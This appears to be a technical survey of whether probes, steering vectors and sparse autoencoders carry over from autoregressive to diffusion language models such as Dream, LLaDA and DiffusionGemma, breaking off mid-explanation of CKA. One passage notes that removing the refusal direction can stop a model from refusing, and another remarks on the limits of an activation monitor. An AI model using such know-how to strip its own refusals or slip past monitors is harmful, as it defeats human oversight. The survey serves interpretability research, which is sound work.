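# Do Probes, Steering Vectors and Sparse Autoencoders Carry Over from Autoregressive to Diffusion Language Models?

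## Diffusion language models, the three tools, and two meanings of transfer

A diffusion language model starts from masked or random tokens (words or pieces of words) and refines many positions over repeated passes. Most language models in use are autoregressive, which means they predict each token from the tokens before it, writing from left to right. Researchers used autoregressive models to develop their methods for studying the insides of language models, and three of those methods are now standard. A linear probe is a linear classifier that reads a property of the text from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing its output. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to push the output towards a concept or behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from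 a large learned set.

Between 2024 and 2026, several groups released diffusion language models with billions of parameters. Some were trained from random weights, others from the weights of an existing autoregressive model. Tools developed for autoregressive models may not work on either kind, because a diffusion model takes in masked or noisy text, usually lets each position use context from both sides, and recomputes the same position many times. But the network is still a transformer, and results from a larger change of architecture are encouraging. In *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) found that most of the transformer methods they tried, including steering, also work on recurrent networks, which compress the preceding text into a running state.

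### How the two kinds of model write a sentence

An autoregressive model breaks the probability of a text into a chain of next-token predictions. For a sequence $x$ of $L$ tokens,

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(x^i \mid c^i),$$

where $x^i$ is the $i$-th token, $c^i$ is all the text before it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Take the sentence "The lake froze early this year", and count each word as one token. The model picks "The", then "lake" given "The", then "froze" given "The lake", and so on for six passes. A causal mask in the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, enforces the order by hiding everything to the right of the current position.

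A masked diffusion model starts from six blanks. At each denoising step, meaning one pass in which the model updates its guesses for the unfinished text, it predicts every blank at once, keeps some of the predictions and blanks out the others again. Three steps might go like this:

| Denoising step | Mask rate | Text going in | Guesses for the blanks | Text coming out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | □ □ □ □ □ □ | The, lake, was, cold, this, year | The □ □ □ □ year |
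| 2 | 2/3 | The □ □ □ □ year | lake, froze, over, this | The lake □ □ this year |
| 3 | 1/3 | The lake □ □ this year | froze, early | The lake froze early this year |

The mask rate is the share of tokens hidden from the model at a given step. To go from a mask rate $t$ to a lower rate $s$, the procedure masks a fraction $s/t$ of the new guesses again: four of six after the first step, two of four after the second, and none at the end. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme for LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. In theory the guesses to discard should be chosen at random, but in practice LLaDA's sampler often discards those in which the model has least confidence. A user can trade quality for speed by lowering the number of steps.

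Training runs the process backwards. It takes a clean text $x_0$, draws a mask rate $t$ uniformly between 0 and 1, hides each token independently with probability $t$ to get a damaged text $x_t$, and scores the model on how well it recovers the hidden tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} -\log p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over texts, mask rates and random maskings. $M$ is the set of masked positions in $x_t$, and the sum runs only over these. $p_\theta(x_0^i \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position $i$ after processing the whole damaged text. At mask rate $t$ only about $tL$ tokens enter the sum, so the factor $1/t$ brings it back to the scale of the full text. Suppose that training produces "The lake □ □ this year" with $t = 1/3$, and that the model gives "froze" a probability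 of 0.5 and "early" 0.25. Using natural logarithms, the bracket then contributes $3 \times (0.69 + 1.39) \approx 6.2$ to the loss.

Older masked models such as BERT also learned to fill in blanks, but at a fixed masking ratio. Varying the ratio trains the model on everything from fully masked to nearly complete text, the same range it encounters during generation. With a varying ratio, the loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ is also an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the data, as Nie and colleagues note, the quantity that autoregressive training minimises directly.

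DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, uses random tokens as noise instead of masks, drawing them uniformly from its vocabulary. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it starts each block of text, or canvas, from 256 random tokens. At each step it accepts its most confident predictions and fills every other position with new random tokens. It can still replace a token it accepted earlier in the same canvas. It takes at most 48 steps per canvas, and about 12 on average. Google's announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), compares an ordinary language model to a typewriter and this one to a printing press. The comparison conveys that DiffusionGemma works on many tokens in parallel, but not that it can revise them.

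DiffusionGemma also passes a self-conditioning signal, in addition to tokens, from each step to the next. To compute it, the model averages the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input), weighted by the probability it gives each token, and runs the result through a small network. This lets the model carry forward several candidate words for a position where the token is still undecided. The descriptions of the masked models below don't mention such a signal, so findings about DiffusionGemma's intermediate steps may not apply to them.

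### The residual stream, and why a direction can stand for a concept

In a transformer, every token position has a vector, typically a few thousand numbers long, to which each layer adds its output. This is the residual stream. Writing $h^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at one position after layer $\ell$, and $\Delta^{(k)}$ for what layer $k$ adds,

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \Delta^{(1)} + \Delta^{(2)} + \dots + \Delta^{(\ell)},$$

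where $h^{(0)}$ is the embedding of the token. The layers communicate through this running sum. If an early layer adds a multiple of some vector $v$ whenever the text is in French, a later layer can pick that up with a dot product $v \cdot h$, provided nothing in between has written much along $v$. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, put the underlying fact in general terms: every operation that reads from the stream or writes to it does so through a linear transformation. A direction is therefore a natural unit for such a network to use. There is also plenty of room, since a space with thousands of dimensions holds far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions.

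The idea that transformers store concepts along directions is a working hypothesis. It has a lot of support on autoregressive models, but it isn't guaranteed to hold for any particular concept. An autoregressive model produces one vector at each position and layer, and that vector depends only on the text up to that position. A diffusion model produces a new one at every step. In the lake example, the fourth position gets a new vector each time, while the model's guess for it goes from "cold" to "over" to "early". Each vector reflects a different mask rate and a different set of visible neighbours on both sides. Anyone who fits a tool on a diffusion model has to choose among these vectors or mix them.

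### The three tools

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. Given an activation $h$, it estimates the probability that the text has some property $y$, for instance that it is in French:

$$P(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The researcher collects activations on labelled examples and fits the weight vector $w$ and the offset $b$ to predict the labels. The vector $w$ gives the direction along which the classes separate, and $b$ sets where the dividing line falls. An accurate probe shows that the information can be read linearly from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

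Steering addresses that gap by intervening. The simplest recipe takes the difference between two averages,

$$v = \mu_{+} - \mu_{-},$$

where $\mu_{+}$ is the mean activation on texts that show the concept and $\mu_{-}$ the mean on texts that do not. Adding the vector pushes the model towards the concept, and a projection deletes whatever component the activation already has along it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v \quad\text{(addition)}, \qquad h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u, \quad u = \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert} \quad\text{(projection)}.$$

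$\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value steers in the opposite direction. If $\mu_{+}$ comes from requests that a model refuses and $\mu_{-}$ from requests it answers, then $v$ is the refusal direction. This is probably the most closely studied steering vector in safety research, because removing it can stop the model from refusing.

Probes and steering vectors require the researcher to name the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It has an encoder, which turns the activation into a long list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

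$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h + b_E), \qquad \hat{h} = W_D f + b_D.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_D$ is one direction, and the columns together make up the feature dictionary. Training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1,$$

so that the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ stays close to $h$ while the penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps most feature strengths at zero. A common variant, the Top-K autoencoder, enforces sparsity by keeping only the $K$ largest strengths. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, train dictionaries of about 16,000 directions in this way on two diffusion models. A researcher then inspects the texts on which a feature is strongest and tries to work out what it stands for. The dictionary also supplies steering vectors, since any of its columns can take the place of $v$ in the addition formula.

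These tools are imperfect even on autoregressive models. On two Gemma 2 models, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) found that plain prompting steered the output better than every other method in their comparison, including steering vectors and SAEs. A fair test on a diffusion model therefore needs an autoregressive result for comparison, because a mediocre steering score may be due to the limits of steering rather than to diffusion.

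### Method transfer and direct transfer

In this literature, "transfer" can mean two things. Method transfer means that the procedure works when the researcher fits the tool from scratch on the diffusion model, with new activations and probe weights and perhaps a new choice of positions and steps. Direct transfer means that a tool fitted on one model works on another without refitting, so the researcher can use the autoregressive model's $w$, $v$ or $W_D$ unchanged in the diffusion model.

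Authors do not always distinguish the two meanings. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, suspect that many standard interpretability tools "can be directly applied" to DiffusionGemma because it is mostly an ordinary transformer. Their examples mostly concern running existing techniques on the new model, which is method transfer, although "directly" could also suggest reusing fitted tools. The forum post *Does DiffusionGemma do latent reasoning* tests the stronger claim that fitted tools carry over, by applying probes and difference-in-means vectors fitted on Gemma 4 to DiffusionGemma. In part of their paper, Wang and colleagues also reuse a fitted tool, but they move a dictionary from a base diffusion model to its instruction-tuned version, not from an autoregressive model to a diffusion model.

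Direct transfer is good evidence for method transfer. If a probe from an autoregressive model separates French from English on a diffusion model, then the diffusion model's activations are separable along at least one direction, and a newly fitted probe should find that direction or a better one, given enough data. But method transfer does not imply direct transfer, because two models may each have an excellent French direction while the direction from one is useless in the other.

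Method transfer can also require new design choices. Wang and colleagues say that the autoregressive recipe for SAEs cannot be used unchanged, and that it leaves open which token positions should supply training activations when part of the text is masked and how to apply a steering vector that now acts at every denoising step. Failure with one set of choices does not rule out success with another, so negative results on method transfer are harder to interpret than positive ones.

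### Why direct transfer needs shared coordinates

The obstacle to reusing a tool is that the axes of the residual stream are largely arbitrary. Let $R$ be a rotation, and replace every activation $h$ by $Rh$. A layer that used to compute $Wh$ can use the matrix $WR^{\top}$ instead, and since $R^{\top}R$ is the identity,

$$(WR^{\top})(Rh) = Wh.$$

Applying $R$ to everything the layers write as well gives a network with identical outputs but different internal coordinates. Elhage and colleagues tried this on a 200-million-parameter model, after changing its normalisation step to treat all directions alike. A random rotation changed the loss much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds.

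Training from random weights produces one set of coordinates from this enormous family, and nothing in the loss pushes two separate runs towards the same one. Suppose model A has two-dimensional activations, in which the first coordinate is positive for French and negative for English, and the second is positive for formal text and negative for informal. A formal French sentence might have the activation $(2, 1)$ and a formal English one $(-2, 1)$. A probe for French with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$ gives them scores of 2 and −2, so it classifies both correctly.

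Model B is the same network rotated by 90 degrees, so that $(a, b)$ becomes $(-b, a)$. The French sentence is now at $(-1, 2)$ and the English one at $(-1, -2)$. Model A's probe scores both sentences −1 and classifies both as English, so direct transfer fails completely. The information is still in model B, and a new probe with $w = (0, 1)$ recovers the scores 2 and −2 exactly, so method transfer works perfectly.

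Steering model B with model A's French vector $(1, 0)$ makes the text less formal without changing its language, because model B encodes formality along $(-1, 0)$. In a realistic space, a borrowed vector will usually be poorly aligned with every concept of interest, since two random directions in $d$ dimensions have a cosine similarity of roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or about 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096.

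The coordinates of real models are not fully interchangeable. Elhage and colleagues observed a few coordinates with extreme values and suspect that Adam, the standard training algorithm, causes them because it rescales each coordinate of the weights separately. This is of limited help to direct transfer because, even if training favours the coordinate axes, a model trained from a new random start may put the same feature on a different axis or give it the opposite sign.

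A converted model is a diffusion language model whose training started from the weights of an autoregressive model. It does not have the problem at the first step of its diffusion training, because its weights are still those of its source model and every direction means what it meant before. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares converted models with their source models because each pair shares an architecture, an initialisation and a tokenizer, which makes differences easier to attribute to the conversion. How much the later training changes what the directions mean is an open question.

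A probe can still work after moderate drift. If model B's coordinates differ from model A's by 20 degrees instead of 90, the old probe gives the French sentence a score of about 1.5 and the English one about −2.2, so it still classifies both correctly. Drift can also shift the activations instead of rotating them. Suppose the new training adds $(-3, 0)$ to every activation and changes nothing else. The original scores of 2 and −2 become −1 and −5. French still ranks above English, but the probe classifies both as English because its offset $b$ was fitted before the shift. Transfer would look perfect on a measure based on ranking, even though accuracy would be only 50%, the same as guessing.

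The tools should differ in how much drift they tolerate. A constant shift cancels out of a difference of means, so a steering vector that is used by addition mainly needs its direction to stay the same. A probe needs the same direction and, for yes-or-no classification, the same offset. A sparse autoencoder has the strictest requirements because it relies on thousands of directions and on encoder thresholds that determine whether each feature activates. Sparse autoencoders should therefore be the first to fail under direct transfer, but this prediction comes from the formulas and has to be checked against the experiments.

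### The models

Four models carry most of the evidence.

| Model | Source model | Size | Type of noise | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | mask tokens | bidirectional |
| DiffuLLaMA | LLaMA-2-7B | 7B | mask tokens | bidirectional |
| DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25.2B, of which 3.8B active per token | random tokens | causal over the context, bidirectional within a 256-token canvas |
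| LLaDA | none (random weights) | 8B | mask tokens | bidirectional |

Gong, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) produced DiffuLLaMA in *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models*. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2025) built on this approach in *Dream 7B*, keeping the exact configuration of their source model, Qwen2.5-7B. They said this was meant to keep diffusion training aligned with the representations the source model had already learned. Dream 7B's diffusion training used 580 billion tokens, compared with 2.3 trillion for LLaDA.

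DiffusionGemma differs from the other diffusion models in ways that probably favour direct transfer. It processes the prompt with causal attention and no noise, just as Gemma 4 does, so a tool that reads prompt activations can be used under nearly the same conditions it was fitted under. Its weights also run autoregressively in Gemma 4's architecture. An experimenter can therefore switch the attention pattern while holding the weights fixed, and measure separately how the new weights and the new attention affect a transferred tool.

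LLaDA has no source model, so there is no obvious autoregressive model to pair it with for direct transfer. Wang and colleagues compared it with LLaMA-3-8B, which is similar in size and design but has a different tokenizer and was trained on different data. The comparison can provide some evidence about method transfer, but these differences prevent it from isolating the effect of diffusion. Nie and colleagues trained a closer match for a small LLaDA, a 1-billion-parameter autoregressive model with the same architecture and training data.

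The name LLaDA can also mislead. *LLaDA2.0* (2025) describes models of up to 100 billion parameters that start from autoregressive checkpoints, so they belong with Dream. The successor that starts from random weights is iLLaDA. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Min and colleagues (2026) trained it on 12 trillion tokens and kept the original LLaDA's size of 8 billion parameters.

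## How an autoregressive checkpoint becomes a diffusion model

Converting an autoregressive model changes its input, attention pattern and training loss, but keeps nearly all of the network. To make DiffuLLaMA, Gong and colleagues copied the weights of LLaMA-2-7B, removed the causal mask, hid a random share of the input tokens and continued training with the denoising loss. They kept the autoregressive convention that each position predicts the token to its right. They left out the time embedding, an input that some diffusion models use to represent how noisy the text is. Ye and colleagues used the same general method for Dream.

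The conversion training is short compared with the original training. DiffuLLaMA was trained on 60 billion tokens, about 3% of the 2 trillion used for LLaMA-2, and Dream on 580 billion, about 3% of the 18 trillion used for Qwen2.5. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA from scratch, which took 130,000 hours of H800 GPU time and about four times as many tokens as Dream. Token counts are only a rough guide to how far a converted model's weights have moved, because the learning rate also matters. Ye and colleagues found that a high rate quickly destroys the left-to-right knowledge in the copied weights, while a very low one keeps the model from learning to denoise.

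### Opening the attention mask

The six-token sentence "The lake froze early this year" has 36 ordered pairs of positions, including each position paired with itself. Causal attention allows 21 of these pairs, and converting the model to diffusion allows the other 15 as well. In the source model, the activation at "lake" depends only on "The lake". In Dream or DiffuLLaMA, it also depends on the visible tokens to the right, so the same word with the same left context can have many different activations.

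In autoregressive models, researchers often take activations from the last token of the prompt, because it is the only prompt position that can attend to the whole prompt. Without the causal mask, every prompt position can. Prompt activations are also no longer fixed. In Dream, prompt tokens attend to the response, so a probe on the prompt can give a different score at each denoising step even though the prompt stays the same.

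The attention mask can be opened gradually or all at once. Gong and colleagues opened a growing share of the blocked connections over 10,000 steps in their GPT-2 conversions, but opened all of them at once for LLaMA-2. Gradual opening seems to matter little. In an ablation, skipping it lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, only from 45.4 to 43.3. When Ye and colleagues converted a 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, the switch to full attention caused a high loss at the start, but throughout a run of 200 billion tokens the loss stayed below that of a model trained from random weights.

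*From Next-Token to Next-Block* (2025) treats an autoregressive model as a diffusion model that denoises blocks of one token, and enlarges the blocks to 32 tokens over the first 2,500 of 4,000 training steps. On two Qwen3 models and openPangu-7B, this gave higher average benchmark scores than random annealing or opening the mask all at once. These scores don't show whether the gradual change also disturbs the inherited directions less, though that seems plausible.

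Another option is to keep part of the causal mask. *PreDiff-LM* (2026) keeps attention causal over the prompt and makes it bidirectional only over the text to be filled in. Starting from pretrained weights, the model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) below 50 in 8,000 training steps, while MDLM, a masked diffusion baseline, needed about 350,000 steps. This design is attractive for reusing probes on prompts because each prompt token still attends to the same text as in the source model.

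### Blanks in the input, predictions one place to the left

LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5 learned from unmasked text. Conversion draws mask rates uniformly between 0 and 1, so on average half of the tokens are masked. Every masked token enters the first layer as the same vector, and any information specific to its position has to arrive through attention. A probe in an early layer therefore has very little information to use at a masked token. Tools from the source model should be most likely to work at visible tokens and low mask rates, where the input looks most like ordinary text.

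It is easier to go wrong about where a prediction is located. In an autoregressive model the hidden state at position $i$ carries the prediction for position $i+1$. Dream and DiffuLLaMA keep this one-position shift, whereas LLaDA predicts each blank at the blank itself. With the half-finished sentence from the earlier example, the difference looks like this:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
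| Input | The | lake | □ | □ | this | year |
| Token predicted here in Dream | lake | froze | early | this | year | next token |
| Token predicted here in LLaDA | The | lake | froze | early | this | year |

Only the predictions of "froze" and "early" count towards the loss. Dream predicts "froze" at the position of "lake", a visible word, and predicts "early" at the blank where "froze" belongs. To see what Dream will write in a blank, a researcher has to read the activations one position to the left. Collecting activations at the masked positions of both models would mix vectors LLaDA uses to predict the word in that blank with vectors Dream uses to predict the word after it.

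Conversion is easier when the model keeps the shift, so that each position still predicts the next token. When Gong and colleagues dropped the shift, the GSM8K score fell from 45.4 to 33.5, a far larger loss than from skipping the gradual opening of the attention mask. *TESS 2* (2025), which describes another converted model, reports faster convergence with the shift, although in theory the model could learn the same thing without it. Keeping the shift should also help probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders transfer directly. Without it, training would have to make every position predict its own token instead of the next one, which would probably change the late layers most. The last prompt token also keeps some of its special status, because it still predicts the first token of the response.

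Even so, the hidden states are trained for a partly different task. Autoregressive training penalises a bad prediction at every position, while Dream's loss counts a position only when the next token is masked. In the table, "year" is visible, so the loss doesn't directly penalise the state at "this" for failing to predict it. That state may still predict "year" as it did before the conversion, or diffusion training may use that capacity for something else.

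Dream also changes how much each blank counts. Ye and colleagues replace the factor $1/t$ in the denoising loss with a weight that depends on how close the blank is to visible text. For a blank at position $n$,

$$w_n = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\ \text{visible}} p\,(1-p)^{|n-i|-1},$$

where $p$ sets how quickly the influence of a visible token fades with distance. Take $p = 0.5$ and the input "The □ □ □ □ year". The blank for "lake", next to a visible word, gets a weight of about 0.28, and the blank for "froze" gets 0.19. Dream's training therefore concentrates on blanks near visible text. A tool fitted there may work less well in the middle of a long empty stretch, so a fair test should cover both.

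### DiffusionGemma: a fixed prompt and a noisy canvas

Google DeepMind built DiffusionGemma from the final, post-trained version of Gemma 4. Dream started from a base model and was instruction-tuned on 1.8 million examples after the conversion. DiffusionGemma can therefore inherit behaviour from its source model, such as refusing harmful requests, whereas the instruction-tuned Dream had to learn it separately.

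The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* describes a model that uses one set of weights in two modes. In the first, the model processes the prompt with causal attention and stores its keys and values, the vectors that later positions use to attend to a token. In the second, it denoises the canvas, whose tokens attend to the stored prompt and to one another. Prompt tokens cannot attend to the canvas, so their activations stay the same through every denoising step. Once a canvas is complete, the model processes it again with causal attention and stores its keys and values so that the next canvas can attend to them.

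Each output token has a series of activations from the noisy canvas and one more from the causal pass over the finished text. The causal pass is close to what Gemma 4 would do with the same text, so it is a natural place to try a Gemma 4 probe. But a monitor that reads only this pass can't catch a problem until the model has finished writing the 256-token canvas.

Conditions inside the canvas are much less familiar. A mask token would show that a position is blank, but an early canvas in DiffusionGemma is filled with random tokens. It might contain a French verb next to a bracket and half a chemical name, and a probe for French might respond to this noise. The sampler also keeps adding noise. It ranks positions by entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the token there, and accepts the most certain ones until their combined entropy reaches a small limit. It gives every other position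 a new random token, even if the model's best guess there was already right. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, a token accepted earlier can also be replaced if new context makes it improbable.

The self-conditioning signal preserves the guesses that the sampler overwrites. In the notation of the previous section, and leaving aside details of scaling, the residual stream at canvas position $i$ starts from

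$$h_i^{(0)} = E_{x_i} + g\left(\sum_{v} p_i(v)\,E_v\right).$$

Here $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, $x_i$ is the current token on the canvas, $p_i(v)$ is the probability the model gave $v$ at the previous step, and $g$ is the small network that processes the signal. Suppose the model was 60% sure of "froze" and 40% sure of "melted", and the sampler then put a random bracket at that position. The new activation starts from the bracket's embedding plus a transformed blend of the embeddings of "froze" and "melted", a kind of input Gemma 4 never had.

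The blend may differ less from ordinary token embeddings than it seems to. When Engels and colleagues limited the signal to the eight most probable tokens at each position, or in a separate test to tokens with a probability above 3%, DiffusionGemma did as well on their benchmarks as with the full signal. From one step to the next, the model therefore mostly needs a mixture of a few embeddings that Gemma 4 already had.

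DiffusionGemma also seems to have dropped the one-position shift inside the canvas, since the equations in both papers take the token at canvas position $i$ from the output at position $i$. In autoregressive use, the same weights still predict the next token, with scores between those of DiffusionGemma and the original Gemma 4. If the equations are taken literally, a hidden state predicts the token at its own position in diffusion mode and the next token in autoregressive mode, so a tool that reads predictions has to shift by one position when the mode changes.

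DiffusionGemma started with Gemma 4's weights but couldn't denoise at all before fine-tuning. The first training stage taught it to recover canvases in which each token had been replaced by a random one with probability $t$. A second stage combined reinforcement learning with training to finish in fewer steps, and raised the output from 5 tokens per pass to nearly 20. Because of this stage, which Dream and DiffuLLaMA didn't have, differences between Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma may come from the reinforcement learning as well as from the switch to diffusion.

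At small scale, an autoregressive model can be converted directly to diffusion with random-token noise, without an intermediate masked model. *Unifusion* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this with GPT-2 models of 124 and 355 million parameters, gradually opening the attention mask. In a comparison on the smaller model, converting to a masked model first gave about the same best perplexity, so the intermediate step is not needed.

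Jiang and colleagues treated GPT-2's output, shifted by one place, as a prediction of the clean token from context. They also tried treating the same output as a prediction already updated on the noisy token at that position. The first version had a 48.6% lower average loss over the first 2,000 updates, and the second caught up only after about 10,000 updates. An autoregressive model's output apparently needs little reinterpretation to serve as a denoiser's output. However, the method does add one unfamiliar input, the noise level, which the model receives through parameters that GPT-2 did not have. DiffuLLaMA does not receive the noise level explicitly.

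### Weight changes in Qwen3 and SDAR

The most direct way to see how much a conversion changed would be to subtract the old weights from the new ones. An informal set of experiments did something close to this with SDAR, a 4-billion-parameter model converted from Qwen3. SDAR writes blocks of tokens from left to right and denoises the tokens within each block together. The experimenters defined three differences:

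$$D_1 = \theta_{\text{Qwen3-Thinking}} - \theta_{\text{Qwen3}}, \quad D_2 = \theta_{\text{SDAR-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{SDAR}}, \quad D_3 = \theta_{\text{Qwen3}} - \theta_{\text{SDAR}}.$$

$D_1$ is the weight change that turned Qwen3 into a reasoning model. $D_2$ is the weight change from fine-tuning SDAR on reasoning data for 300 steps with LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices. The autoregressive fine-tuning changed the weights most in the middle layers, 14 to 23, by about 22%. The diffusion fine-tuning changed them most in layers 1 to 10 and 32 to 33, by about 3%. The cosine similarity between $D_1$ and $D_2$ was 0.001. The experimenters concluded from this that the two kinds of model learn reasoning in perpendicular directions.

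The conversion itself is $D_3$, but the write-up gives neither its size nor its distribution over the layers, and none of these figures describes it. The comparison of $D_1$ with $D_2$ sets a full reasoning model against 300 steps of light tuning, so a difference in size would be expected. The low cosine is also unsurprising for two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions. Attributing it to diffusion would require a control, such as the cosine between two separate fine-tunings of Qwen3 itself.

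The experimenters then tried to move reasoning ability into SDAR by adding to its weights a multiple of $D_1$, a weight difference of the kind known as a task vector. Unmodified SDAR solved 86 to 89% of the GSM8K problems, but it solved none with the task vector added at strengths from 0.01 to 0.5. More elaborate merging methods also failed, and the merged models either stopped generating immediately or repeated a single word. But a blend of 90% SDAR and 10% Qwen3 across all layers still scored 87%.

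These results are hard to reconcile. If the Qwen3 model in the blend was the reasoning version, as the aim of the experiment suggests, then the blend is approximately

$$0.9\,\theta_{\text{SDAR}} + 0.1\,\theta_{\text{Qwen3-Thinking}} = \theta_{\text{SDAR}} + 0.1\,(D_1 + D_3).$$

It contains a tenth of the task vector and does no visible harm, while a hundredth of the task vector alone supposedly destroys the model. A software error seems a more likely explanation for the collapse than the directions being perpendicular.

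A layer swap that the experimenters counted as a failure may be the most informative result for direct transfer. They replaced layer 6 of the tuned SDAR with layer 6 of Qwen3, and the model still solved 58 to 80% of the problems. When they had instead set that layer's weights to zero, SDAR solved only 6.25%, though probably on a much smaller sample. So Qwen3's layer can take SDAR's residual stream as input and produce output that the later layers can mostly use. This would be very unlikely if the two models had unrelated coordinates, even though a measure of activation similarity drops sharply at this layer. The swap did not improve reasoning, but a probe or steering vector needs only the shared coordinates.

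### Conversion with aligned hidden states

Nothing in the denoising loss rewards a converted model for keeping its source model's directions. Peng, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Retrain—Align*, add a term that does. They keep a frozen copy of the source model and run it causally on the clean text $x_0$. The model under conversion processes the damaged text $x_t$ with bidirectional attention, and training pulls its hidden states towards those of the frozen copy:

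$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}} + \lambda\,\underset{\ell,\,i}{\operatorname{mean}}\left[1 - \cos\left(h^{(\ell)}_{\text{new},\,i}(x_t),\ h^{(\ell)}_{\text{source},\,i}(x_0)\right)\right].$$

The mean is over layers $\ell$ and positions $i$, and $\lambda$ defaults to 10. The formula omits an auxiliary loss that is the same with and without alignment. At a blank, the new model has to produce a state like the one the source model computes from the real word, so it has to infer that word from context.

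Peng and colleagues converted Qwen3 models into diffusion models using code-heavy data and tested them on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Their main measure is the share of problems solved in at least one of ten attempts. After 200,000 training steps, alignment raised this share from 24.9% to 31.0% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and from 31.1% to 40.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. They also report up to four times faster training. Training on a sample of 0.8 billion tokens worked better than training on the full 50 billion for the same number of steps, so the smaller sample saves data but not computation.

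They also scaled the method up to 4 billion parameters. With ten attempts, this model scored 61.6% to Dream's 59.2%, but with a single attempt it scored only 30.5% to Dream's 56.7%. It is also well behind Dream on MBPP, another set of programming problems. The matched comparisons at the smaller sizes are better evidence for the method.

The alignment term would have little to correct if ordinary conversion left the hidden states unchanged, so the gains suggest that these states drift enough to hurt performance. Part of that drift may come from the training settings. Both versions trained at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, three times the rate used for 800 billion tokens of LLaDA's training. Ye and colleagues had warned that a high rate erodes what a converted model inherits, so a baseline trained at a lower rate might have gained less from alignment.

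Alignment could help direct transfer because cosine similarity measures whether directions match, and a steering vector depends mainly on direction. But cosine similarity ignores length. Suppose a probe classifies a text as French when $w \cdot h - 3$ is positive and as English otherwise. An activation with $w \cdot h = 2$ scores $-1$, so the probe classifies the text as English. If conversion doubles the length of every activation without changing its direction, the cosine similarity is still 1, but the score becomes $4 - 3 = 1$ and the probe classifies the text as French. A change in length can also push a sparse autoencoder's features across their thresholds. And a concept that accounts for only a small part of the activation can be lost while the average cosine similarity stays high.

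How much alignment would help also depends on which positions it covers. In the paper's main text, the alignment term covers every position, but in the appendix it covers only masked positions. If the appendix is correct, nothing directly constrains the activations at visible words, where a probe trained on the autoregressive model would otherwise be most likely to work.

In one variant, Peng and colleagues froze the embeddings and the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, and trained only attention and normalisation. The 1.7-billion-parameter model did slightly better this way and trained up to twice as fast. The frozen blocks still read from and write to the residual stream along the same directions as in Qwen3, so a large part of the old coordinate system is preserved by construction. This makes the variant an especially good candidate for reusing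 Qwen3's probes, steering vectors and feature dictionaries, but they tested their models only on writing code.

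## How similar the representations remain

Peng and colleagues' gains from alignment suggest that conversion changes a model's hidden states, but they don't show by how much. Researchers have compared Dream with Qwen2.5 by recording how activations change from layer to layer inside each model and comparing the resulting profiles. For DiffusionGemma and a converted Qwen3 model, others have run the same text through the converted model and its source and compared the activations directly.

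### Cosine similarity and CKA

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}.$$

It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. To draw a layer profile, a researcher takes the activation at each token position $i$ before and after a layer and averages over positions:

$$s_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_i\ \cos\left(h_i^{(\ell)},\ h_i^{(\ell+1)}\right).$$

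A cosine near 1 between a layer's input and output means that the layer changed the activation's direction only slightly, but small changes can accumulate across layers. If a layer adds a perpendicular vector a third as long as the activation, the cosine is still about 0.95. After twelve such layers, if all the additions are perpendicular to one another, the cosine between the first and last activations is only $0.95^{12} \approx 0.54$.

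A comparison of two models A and B uses one activation from each, at the same layer and token:

$$c_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_i\ \cos\left(h_{A,i}^{(\ell)},\ h_{B,i}^{(\ell)}\right).$$

This measure comes closest of those here to capturing what direct transfer requires, because it falls if model B stores the same information along different directions.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does not need shared coordinates. The researcher collects activations on $n$ inputs as the rows of a matrix, $X$ for model A and $Y$ for model B, and subtracts the average row from each. The product $K_X = XX^{\top}$ then contains the dot product of every pair of inputs in model A, and $K_Y = YY^{\top}$ contains the same for model B. Linear CKA is the cosine similarity between these two tables of numbers:

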